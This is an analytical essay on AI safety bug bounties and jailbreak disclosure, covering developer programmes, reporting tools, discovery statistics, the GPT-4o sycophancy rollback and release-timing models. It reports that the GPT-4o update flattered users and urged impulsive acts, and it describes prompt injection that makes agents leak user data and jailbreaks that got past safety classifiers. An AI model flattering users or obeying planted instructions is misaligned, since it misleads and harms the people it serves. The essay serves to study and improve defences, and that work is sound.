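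The ban on discussing fixed jailbreaks is harder to justify than the rest. A fixed jailbreak might still work against another company's model, but that risk justifies delaying publication or leaving out details, not requiring permission indefinitely. Under the current rule, the public depends on Anthropic to report what participants found. The February demonstration was more open, and Anthropic published the results and the winners' names.

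### What a bounty before release can test

These bounties work best on a safeguard with a clearly defined purpose, because the developer can specify in advance what counts as a failure, check each claim against the same standard and estimate how much work an attack takes. The developer can also reuse successful attacks to test later versions. For example, the release-candidate classifiers for Claude Opus 4 blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for the previous system.

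But this kind of bounty doesn't reward anyone for noticing that a safeguard blocks too much. The prototype withstood two months of attacks while refusing nearly half of ordinary traffic. A filter that refused everything would have done even better in the bounty, so developers have to measure false refusals separately.

This kind of bounty is even less suited to finding unexpected behaviour, because there is no forbidden question for participants to get the model to answer and no helpful-only reply for the grader to compare against. Microsoft's bounty was broader because its reviewers could recognise a critical vulnerability they had not predicted. An AI developer could likewise offer discretionary rewards for any serious unexpected behaviour, but a few hundred participants might never encounter a rare one.

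A safeguard that survives a bounty may also be weaker in the finished product. Anthropic warned that its deployed classifiers might be easier to beat than those in the February demonstration, because they were smaller and it was aiming for fewer false refusals. The private bounty tested only a chatbot with preset questions, so it did not show how well the classifiers would work in other settings.

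Other defences exist only in real use. Anthropic can investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and update the classifiers when it discovers an attack. During the demonstration, it left them unchanged so that participants had a fixed target. Someone who needed 50 hours to break through in the demonstration might have attracted an investigation long before succeeding against the public product.

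## Bounties and flaw reports after release

Once a model is public, anyone with an account can look for faults in it, but getting the developer to act on one may be harder. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, using the company's email address for problems with its models. The email contained screenshots of the model's answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026), which Barton-Cooper wrote with Adam Gleave. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

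When a report goes well, the developer reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, and fixes it. The developer then pays the tester if the programme offers rewards, and agrees with the tester on what to publish. A report can fail at any of these steps, or earlier if the tester can't find out where to send it.

### Finding somewhere to report

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, or which channel applied to which fault. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report.

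Most large developers have no programme for jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them from any vulnerability programmes they have, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they could flag an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method that produced it, and they received no acknowledgement.

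OpenAI and Anthropic do more. Their main programmes for safety faults in public models have quite different rules.

| Programme | Faults it covers | Who can take part | Top reward | What participants can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Open to the public | $7,500 | Findings, with OpenAI's permission |
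| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that pass a fixed biosafety challenge | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | No findings, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that answer a fixed set of biological questions | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | No findings without Anthropic's permission |
| Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 | Jailbreaks for hacking | Anyone | None | Findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |

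OpenAI launched the Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, mainly for faults in agents, AI systems that take actions such as browsing the web (OpenAI, 2026). In prompt injection, for example, an attacker plants instructions in text that a user's agent will read, and the agent may follow them and leak the user's private data. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the maximum reward as $7,500. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this programme but runs private bounties for some of them.

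Those private bounties used to be short. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) took applications for three weeks and covered only GPT-5. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty permanent, starting with GPT-5.6. It introduced rolling applications and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. OpenAI said it would tell participants about later changes in scope, so outsiders can't easily know which models the bounty now covers. The announcement gave no results from earlier rounds.

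Anthropic gives accepted participants free use of its most advanced model, with the same classifiers that protect the public version. One aim is to test whether the company's monitoring detects the attacks, which is hard to learn from a bounty on an unreleased classifier.

The Fable 5 programme is much more open. Anthropic launched it after a dispute with the US government over the model's hacking abilities, and any security researcher can submit a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise its terms but think Anthropic offers them for hacking and not for biological weapons more because of outside pressure than because of the severity of the risk. They may be right about the motive, but there is also a safety reason to treat the two differently, because software companies can patch a vulnerability that an attacker might exploit, while human vulnerability to a biological weapon has no comparable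 fix.

Someone with a weapons jailbreak who isn't in a private bounty can still report it to some companies. Anthropic gives an email address for jailbreaks in the May 2026 rules for its separate security bounty, and OpenAI has directed people to a feedback form. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem slightly when they say that such a person has nowhere safe to report it. But neither route comes with a reward, and the unanswered email to xAI shows that an address doesn't guarantee a reply. A tester who mainly wants to be paid could enter a contest instead. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes one with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models.

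### Why developers limit what they accept

OpenAI says it leaves most model faults out of its security bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code in an afternoon, but the cause of a bad answer may be spread across a model's training. Google similarly says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle them.

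Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic has reported evidence for this, as it could train a new classifier on reported attacks in under an hour. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for universal jailbreaks in biology, which suggests they find such reports useful. The argument for exclusion is stronger for faults such as flattery or made-up facts, because the developer already knows about them and one more example adds little.

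Developers also have to limit the number of reports they check. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or repeat something a search engine would find. Anthropic's security team may close theoretical or false reports from AI tools or automated scanners, and it requires a working demonstration of each flaw. Without rules like these, trivial reports could delay work on dangerous flaws.

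OpenAI's rule for faults outside its listed categories is harder to defend. OpenAI may pay for reports of these faults if they identify a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". An outsider can suggest that an agent ask for confirmation before deleting files, but can hardly specify how to retrain a model they can't inspect. A serious fault with no obvious fix is therefore less likely to earn anything. OpenAI could pay for the discovery and leave the fix to its engineers.

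### Reproducing a fault and rating it

The company next has to reproduce the fault. This can be difficult because the same model may behave differently on a website, through an API or inside another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the tester accessed it and the tester's location, since location may determine which laws apply. Most reporting forms only have a field for the model's name, or leave the tester to add the other details in a free-text box.

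Some faults also appear only occasionally. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises OpenAI for requiring a fault to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. In its announcement, OpenAI applies that figure only to prompt injection and data theft. According to the post, the programme's rules also allow "partial or probabilistic exploits" if their impact is high and the tester can show that the result wasn't a fluke.

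For prompt injection, 50% is still far too high. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. An attacker could also put the same instructions on a popular web page. If 10,000 agents read it and 1% obey, the attacker hijacks about 100 of them.

OpenAI prefers reliable demonstrations because, it says, they help engineers isolate a bug and develop a fix (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). But engineers can also work with a rare fault if they know roughly how rare it is. If an attack still worked 1% of the time after a repair, 300 independent attempts, which a developer can automate, would have only about a 5% chance of missing it. It would be better to ask testers how many times they tried and how often they succeeded, and then weigh that rate against the possible harm.

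The developer also decides how severe a flaw is. Anthropic pays for biological jailbreaks on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric and its own discretion. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, companies listen to reports but dispute how severe the flaws are and set their own timetable for repairs. Companies have an incentive to give low ratings, because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing and may require a larger payment. Testers have the opposite incentive.

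Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for a specialist to apply. They also want testers to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and developers to publish how often they overrule that expert. Anthropic and industry partners have drafted a public severity scale for hacking. Publishing a detailed rubric for biological weapons would be riskier, since an attacker might learn from it which missing pieces of information matter most, but an independent expert could apply a confidential one.

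Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore some reports because a record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them later. This is plausible, but they don't show that it happened in the xAI case. Someone who gets no reply can't tell whether the company is ignoring the report for this reason or has too many messages to answer.

### What the payment figures show

The Effective Altruism Forum post reports that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had made only six awards, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum. OpenAI announced the public programme on 25 March 2026, although the post says it had been running since July 2025, which would make six awards look very low. The post appears to predate 9 July, when OpenAI raised the biological bounty's reward, because it gives the earlier figure of $25,000. The six awards therefore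 probably cover little more than three months, unless OpenAI had been running the programme privately before the announcement.

A few days after the launch, *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* (Quinn) reported two awards averaging $500, or $1,000 in total. If the post's three-month average covered all six awards, they would have totalled $1,500, leaving $500 for the other four. Those four would have averaged $125, half the minimum. Both sources can be right if the first two awards had dropped out of the three-month average by the time of the post.

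Small payments are also normal in bug bounties. Quinn found that OpenAI's security programme had rewarded 417 bugs and paid an average of $590.95 over the previous three months, though the maximum was $100,000. Most reported bugs are minor. The post's author thinks OpenAI most likely gave few safety awards because its systems were already fairly robust, but also suggests that too few people may have known about the programme or that OpenAI may have been rejecting too many reports. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many reports OpenAI received and why it rejected the ones it didn't reward.

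OpenAI's maximum payment is much higher for security bugs than for safety flaws. In November 2026 it raised its security rewards. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, and Pogorelec reports that an exceptional critical finding can now earn $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI also plans short campaigns that pay extra to people who test newly launched features. Pogorelec describes no increase for the safety programme, where the maximum is $7,500. Someone able to find both kinds of fault therefore has a strong reason to spend their time on ordinary security bugs.

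Anthropic pays nothing for jailbreaks of Fable 5, however serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic has warned that someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market if legitimate channels don't pay well. An unpaid programme may still attract people who want recognition or want the fault fixed, and publication rights have some value to researchers. But Anthropic's own warning is a reason to pay them.

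### Secrecy after a repair

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that testers should keep an unfixed jailbreak secret, since attackers could use it against a public model. But they object that the private bounties, including Anthropic's, set no date after which testers can discuss it publicly. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's bounties, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company about its own faults, especially when the company may not pay. Some testers seem to agree. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found mostly critical reactions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biological bounty on the technology forum Hacker News, including one from a user who was interested in the area but thought the agreement was a lot to ask. Forum comments can't show how many capable people stay away. People who stay away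 can publish their jailbreaks on social media, which is worse for safety than a report with a delay.

Under coordinated disclosure, a long-established compromise in software security, the person who finds a flaw keeps it private for a limited time while the company fixes it. OpenAI's security rules have included an aim to authorise publication within 90 days of a report. SecurityWeek reports that the Safety Bug Bounty follows the security programme's rules with some additions, so the same aim probably applies there. It does not apply to the biological bounty, where the confidentiality agreement governs publication instead.

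Anthropic is becoming stricter with other companies about such delays. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives them 30 days before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw it has found in their software, and 45 days for other flaws, down from 90 for both. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, the change applies to flaws reported from January 2027, and generally not to bugs that outsiders report to Anthropic. The company argues that the old deadlines assumed slow, human repairs and a low chance that someone else would find the same bug, and that neither assumption still holds.

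The argument about rediscovery also applies to jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If jailbreaks are that easy to find, silencing one tester protects the public less than it appears to.

A software patch usually removes a particular bug, but a blocked jailbreak may work again with small changes, so there is more reason to withhold a jailbreak's details than a patched bug's. Publishing how long the developer took to block it doesn't carry that risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that testers keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but be allowed to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Testers could also report the flaw to governments and to any other developer whose model has it.

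The freedom to warn other developers about a flaw matters most before the flaw is fixed. Under the private agreements, it is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to OpenAI can then warn Anthropic. In its security bounty, Anthropic already promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations, and it allows the same for Fable 5 jailbreaks. It could add this promise to its biological programme without revealing anything about its classifiers.

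### Legal protection for testers

A tester who asks a model for help with a weapon may be breaking the developer's usage policy, even if they intend to report the answer. Security researchers have a similar problem when they probe a company's computers. Companies often offer them a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Longpre argued in 2025 that researchers needed the same protection when they look for other faults in AI systems.

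The protection is still uneven. OpenAI's bounty rules extend its safe harbour to research on model faults, even though the bounty doesn't pay for them. Anthropic's security policy protects people who look for vulnerabilities under its guidelines, but it excludes jailbreaks from the bounty and only asks people to report them by email. The policy doesn't make clear whether the safe harbour covers jailbreaks. Anthropic also keeps sole discretion over who has acted in good faith.

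The wording matters because the usual rules for security research don't fit jailbreaks well. Anthropic asks researchers not to exploit a vulnerability more than is needed to prove it exists. One harmful answer may be enough to prove that a jailbreak works, but a tester needs many to show that it is universal. The private bounties avoid this problem by giving participants a fixed set of questions and authorising them to seek the answers. A public safe harbour could similarly limit testing to a named set of less dangerous questions.

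A promise not to sue also doesn't stop a developer from closing the tester's account. Anthropic's security policy doesn't promise to keep a researcher's account open, and a monitoring system should flag repeated jailbreak attempts. Developers can't exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, because attackers would make the same claim. They could let testers register in advance, as Anthropic does when it gives bounty participants a separate way to use the model.

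No company can protect a tester from criminal law. Possessing sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, may be a crime even when the tester keeps them only as evidence, so someone who attaches one to a well-meant report could be committing an offence. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems gave any guidance about this.

### One report for several developers

A tester whose jailbreak works on five companies' models may have to fill out a separate form for each. In the talk on in-house evaluation, Longpre said that people who find a flaw tend to keep quiet, email a single company, or post it on social media so that nobody else gets the credit. The proposed alternative was a standard report that someone could send to every affected developer, as well as to suppliers of training data or companies that build products on the model.

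FLARE-AI, which a group of universities released in July 2026, is a working version of this idea. It defines a flaw broadly, as anything that allows a violation of a safety or security policy or causes other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet. The reporting form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops the normal submission and directs the person to the proper authorities.

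The tester's other answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, but a tester can complete up to 30. This is a compromise between testers, who want a short form, and companies, which want enough detail to reproduce the fault. The existing forms ranged from seven fields to 53. FLARE-AI then produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models the tester named. The tester can download the report and send it privately, or have FLARE-AI send it to developers, security agencies and incident databases. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

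Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of the form with security researchers, who used it to report real flaws they had found before. The researchers had trouble with ambiguous terms and with questions that had no "unknown" option, and the team corrected these problems. The tests are useful evidence that people can complete the form, but the team has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They consulted mainly North American and European organisations, so testers elsewhere may have problems that the team didn't hear about.

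Sending a report to more people increases the risk of a leak, because any recipient could leak a jailbreak that hasn't been fixed. FLARE-AI can suggest sending reports to incident databases as well as developers. That may be sensible for a faulty customer-service bot, but a tester with a working biological jailbreak should send the full method only to people who can fix it or respond to the threat. The tester makes the final choice of recipients, which helps only if they understand the risk of a leak.

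FLARE-AI also doesn't independently confirm flaws, settle disputes about severity or pay testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would do all three, using bounty money from participating developers. It would notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, give the companies a limited period to fix the flaw, and then publish figures on repair times. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has helped software companies handle shared vulnerabilities since 1988 and can already receive reports through FLARE-AI.

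Developers can already share this information privately under an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum arranged among its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use it. That would be an easy first step and would help show whether a clearing house is needed for sharing or mainly for independent grading and payment.

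## What each phase is likely to find, and when to stop testing

SecureBio got four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. OpenAI had agreed to five, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A team with four days is unlikely to find a fault that depends on an unusual user, an unusual tool or a very long conversation.

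### Why wide use brings out more faults

Testers examine a model under conditions they choose, and those conditions differ from real use in several ways. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that some failures come from the data or software around a model. People also change how they use a system in response to its answers, and they find uses that nobody planned. In 2016, for example, users provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting abuse. Teachers writing lesson plans use a model very differently from programmers, so an average score across all tasks may not reflect how well the model works for either group.

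These differences multiply, so a model that works in 50 languages and with 20 tools has 1,000 language-tool pairs, even before counting differences in what the user said earlier. A tester who opens a new chat for every question never learns how the model behaves after 200 messages. Ordinary software has a similar problem. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, note that testers often can't reproduce a customer's error even with identical input, because the cause lies in the customer's operating system, files or other software.

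The number of conversations matters too, even when users ask the same kinds of question as testers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of producing that answer, while a billion conversations would produce it about 1,000 times.

Developers can partly correct for testing far fewer queries than users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) showed how to forecast rare failures from a small test. For each query, they estimated the probability p of a harmful answer, even if the model had refused when first asked. They converted each p to a score, −log(−log p), and found that the highest score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted that line to the ten highest scores in a test to estimate how high p would be for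 the worst query in a much larger set.

When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across the main tests, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. The method assumes that users will send the same mix of queries as the testers did and that attackers won't adapt. It can therefore account for a larger number of conversations, but not for a language or tool that the test left out. Most of the experiments also relied on the probabilities the model assigns to words, which outside evaluators can't always access.

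Tests before release are better than wide use at finding other faults. Ordinary users are unlikely to notice that a model is hiding an ability, and most couldn't tell whether its advice on virology would work.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains fairly frankly how the company missed these problems before release.

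OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem from early usage and user feedback. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could have used the faulty version in those few days.

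The update had gone through several checks before launch. Automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. OpenAI's own expert testers were less sure, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no launch test for it. It released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' vague warning, and later called this the wrong decision.

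OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test before launch relied partly on the same kind of rating, so users who enjoyed the flattery could help cause the fault in training and then help the model pass the test.

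So the episode is weaker evidence for the value of mass use than it first appears. Users exposed the fault, but the A/B test had also used real users, and its results favoured the faulty version. A specific test for sycophancy might well have caught the problem before launch, and OpenAI has since said it would add one. It also planned to treat concerns about behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good, and to let volunteers try some models early.

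### What finding nothing proves

Suppose testers attack a safeguard for 1,000 hours, about the length of Anthropic's bounty before Claude Fable 5, and find nothing. If discoveries arrive at random at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000r). That chance is 5% when r is about 0.003 and smaller at any higher rate, so 0.003 per hour is the 95% upper limit on r.

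A limit of 0.003 faults an hour still allows for about 30 faults on average in 10,000 further hours of equal effort, though the true number could be zero. A popular product could reach 10,000 hours very quickly, since that is only one hour each from 10,000 people. To bring the limit for those 10,000 hours down to one fault, testers would first need about 30,000 hours of testing without finding a fault. That would take ten people working 40 hours a week almost a year and a half.

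Anthropic tested its classifiers in a private bounty and a public demonstration, and the results can be roughly compared. The bounty found no universal jailbreaks, which implies an upper limit of about 2.4 for an effort the size of the public demonstration. The demonstration found one and a borderline second, which is within that limit, but the tests differed so much that the agreement may be luck.

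The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful in any case. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bounties on HackerOne. Most programmes had a burst of discoveries within weeks of launch, followed by a long decline. On average, weekly discoveries fell in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so after a year they would be at about a fifth of their first-week level.

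If discoveries per hour of work declined in the same way, the limit of 30 would drop to about 10. But the decline in the HackerOne data is over calendar time, and part of it comes from hunters leaving for newer programmes. A developer who sees only that reports have slowed can't tell whether the remaining faults are harder to find or fewer people are looking.

The rate of discovery can also rise. Maillart and colleagues found that each hunter finds only a limited number of bugs in a programme, probably because each has particular skills and habits and runs out of new ideas. A newcomer with different skills can start finding bugs again. Twitter's programme found bugs at an almost constant rate, and discoveries in the programme of VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch. For AI, a new public technique or a better automated tool could make an hour of attack much more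 productive than it was a month earlier. Expert red-teamers, partly using automated tools, broke a later version of Anthropic's classifiers that had survived a bounty round.

A test that finds no faults is easier to interpret if the developer reports the number of testers and their skills as well as the total hours. Five people with similar backgrounds will try a narrower range of approaches in a thousand total hours than 200 people with varied skills. The result also applies only to the version tested and the fault the testers were looking for, so a thousand hours without a biological jailbreak is no evidence about whether the model flatters users.

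### Who finds a fault first

A missed fault does no harm to the public until the model is released. After that, it matters whether an honest or a hostile finder discovers it first. If honest finders discover a particular fault at a constant rate h, and hostile finders independently discover it at a constant rate m, the chance that a hostile finder is first is m/(h + m).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest finders discover a fault at a rate of 0.02 a day and hostile ones at 0.01. The hostile side then finds it first a third of the time. If a bounty triples the honest rate to 0.06, that falls to one time in seven. A bounty can raise the honest rate by attracting people who would otherwise have worked on something else, and by encouraging those who stumble on a fault to report it. It may also lower the hostile rate if someone who would have sold a jailbreak to criminals takes the reward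 instead.

With the same rates, if an honest finder reports the fault first but the repair takes 14 days, a hostile finder still has about a 13% chance of discovering it before the repair. The total chance that a hostile finder discovers the fault before it is repaired is then about 25%. A one-day repair would reduce that to 15%. Leaving reports unread for two weeks would therefore waste a good part of the bounty's benefit.

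Before release, m is close to zero because hostile finders can't use the model, and honest testers can take their time without hostile finders getting ahead of them. It isn't exactly zero because someone could steal the model or misuse a tester's access, and attackers can develop jailbreaks on the company's previous model, hoping they will carry over to the new one. If those jailbreaks work, hostile finders start release day with a lead.

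The best evidence on this race comes from web browsers. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues analysed over 31,000 security reports about Firefox and Chromium, the software on which Google Chrome is built. They argue that a report is worth little if the company's staff would have found the fault in time anyway, or if no attacker would ever have found it. Some earlier researchers went further, suggesting that repairs might do harm by drawing attackers' attention to faults they would otherwise have missed.

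That argument depends on faults being very hard to rediscover. Atefi and colleagues therefore counted how often a second hunter reported the same fault, and compared development releases, which mostly testers use, with stable releases, which go to everybody.

| | Chromium development | Chromium stable | Firefox development | Firefox stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside hunters who reported faults | 198 | 1,297 | 285 | 413 |
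| Faults that another hunter also reported | 4.3% | 8.6% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Average time to repair | 12 days | 81 days | 103 days | 74 days |

Between 4% and 12% of faults had a second finder, which is enough to matter. Attackers could find a larger share, since they don't file duplicate reports and a fault usually can't be found again once it is repaired.

The stable version of Chromium had more than six times as many bug hunters as the development version, and they had more than six times as long before a fault was fixed, yet they found the same faults only about twice as often. Atefi and colleagues conclude that easy faults tend to be found during development, while harder ones may stay hidden for a long time. Testing before release therefore seems to remove many of the faults that an attacker would find first.

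Attackers concentrated on the released product. All the exploited Chromium faults affected stable releases, as did 89% of those in Firefox. The exact percentages mean little with only 55 known cases across both browsers, but the pattern makes sense because an attacker gains more from a browser that millions of people use. Atefi and colleagues recommend paying bug hunters to spend more time on development releases, which supports Microsoft's decision to pay for faults in the Internet Explorer 11 preview.

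### What software companies got for their money

Bounties have been cheap by software companies' standards. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of payments for Chrome and Firefox. Chrome's programme paid about $580,000 for 501 bounties, or roughly $1,160 each, and Firefox's paid about $570,000 for 190, or $3,000 each. The rewarded reports accounted for 28% of the repaired vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

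Both programmes compared well on cost with hiring full-time security researchers. SecurityWeek's summary of the study put the advantage at two to hundreds of times. Part of the saving comes from not having to pay hunters who find nothing. Most people who received a reward received only one, and hunting for these programmes usually paid less than a full-time job. The payment totals also leave out the time staff spend checking reports, which could be a large expense if many reports are poor.

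The bounties supplemented the companies' own testing, since about three-quarters of the repaired faults came from other sources. In both browsers, outsiders also reported a different mix of faults than internal teams did. In Atefi and colleagues' data, the most common fault in Google's internal Chromium reports was a program reading or writing outside its allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported a program using memory after releasing it. This difference is a good reason to pay for outside testing even if the company's own team is excellent.

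Recruiting more people helps more than getting extra work from the same ones. Across the HackerOne programmes, those with twice as many hunters found about 2.1 times as many bugs. The additional hunters may not have caused all of the increase, because a programme with many easy bugs would attract more people. But the pattern fits the finding that each person soon runs out of bugs they can find in a given product.

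Hunters can also switch to other programmes. For each new programme launched in a given month, existing programmes each received roughly one or two fewer reports. Maillart and colleagues advise companies to keep recruiting newcomers and to publicise major updates, when there are new bugs to find. Interest in an AI developer's permanent bounty will probably fade in the same way, particularly when a rival launches a model with a new bounty.

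### When to stop testing

Software engineers have studied how to choose a release date since at least 1980, when Okumoto and Goel published the first solution based on cost and reliability. The Goel–Okumoto model assumes that a program starts with *a* faults and that testers find each remaining fault at the same rate, *b*. By time *T*, they have found *a*(1 − e^(−*bT*)) faults. Discoveries slow down as fewer faults remain.

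Let c1 be the cost of repairing a fault before release, c2 the higher cost of dealing with it afterwards, and c3 the cost of each further day of testing, including the delay to the product. If all the remaining faults eventually come to light, the total cost of releasing at time T is:

c1 × (faults found by T) + c2 × (faults left at T) + c3 × T

One more day of testing costs c3 and finds abe^(−bT) faults, saving c2 − c1 on each. Testing is worth continuing until the daily discovery rate falls to c3/(c2 − c1), which happens at T = (1/b) × ln(ab(c2 − c1)/c3).

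As an invented example, suppose a product has 100 faults (a) and testing finds the remaining ones at a rate of 5% a day (b). Fixing a fault costs 1 before release (c1) and 11 after it (c2), and each day of testing costs 5 (c3). Testing should then stop when discoveries fall to one every two days, which takes about 46 days. The developer knowingly releases the product with ten faults left, because finding them would cost more than it saved. The total cost is about 430, compared with 1,100 for an immediate release and 570 for testing twice as long.

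*Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) describes two extreme cases. It is best not to test at all if testing or delay is expensive enough, and never to release the product if a fault after release costs too much compared with the product's usefulness.

Between these extremes, the cost of a fault has a small effect on the date. In the table, only c2 changes, and the other invented numbers stay the same.

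| Cost of a fault after release (c2) | Best time to stop | Faults left |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 46 days | 10 |
| 101 | 92 days | 1 |
| 1,001 | 138 days | 0.1 |
| 1,000,001 | 276 days | 0.0001 |

Each tenfold increase in the saving from finding a fault early adds only 46 days of testing. On these figures, nine months of testing would be enough even if a fault cost a million times as much after release as before.

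That conclusion assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. Suppose ten of the 100 faults appear only in a language that none of the testers speaks. Those faults have a discovery rate of zero, so all ten will remain after 276 days, even if discoveries of the other faults have tailed off. Adding a tester who speaks the language would help far more than another month of testing.

A developer also has to estimate a and b while testing is still under way. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, tried this on a record of 397 software faults, updating the estimates at regular intervals. Immediate release first appeared optimal after 30,500 units of testing time, but the cheapest release time turned out to be about 79,400. Releasing at the earlier time would have cost about 21% more than the minimum. Waiting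 until release had appeared optimal many times in a row nearly eliminated the extra cost.

This was a single set of data, and it counted only the faults that testers eventually found. A project with hundreds of recorded faults is also an easier case than a ten-day AI audit, which may produce a handful of findings, too few for an auditor to realistically estimate a and b. The model's more practical use is to make a developer state how much it thinks a delay and a missed fault would each cost.

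Later models also treat the period after release more carefully. In August and Niculescu's model, users report errors, so faults are found faster as more people adopt the product. The damage to the company's reputation also grows with the number of users and faults. August and Niculescu show that better reporting by users can sometimes justify a later release rather than an earlier one.

### Why companies may release too early

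The formula gives the best date for whoever bears the costs. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a software company's choice between fixing its product before release and patching it afterwards. A company pays once to develop a patch and can then send it to every customer for almost nothing, so a company with a large market has an incentive to release a buggier product early and patch it later. A company that is better at patching can release earlier.

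Both the working paper and the 2006 published version of *Sell First, Fix Later* conclude that a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. A plausible reason is that customers would benefit from getting the product sooner, but the company can't collect all of that benefit in the price. So an early release with known faults isn't necessarily bad.

When two companies compete, the one whose product customers value more releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the company also spends more on repairs. The two-company case resembles the AI industry more closely than the monopoly does. Vadlamani and colleagues likewise argue that competition pushes AI companies to put rapid release ahead of careful evaluation.

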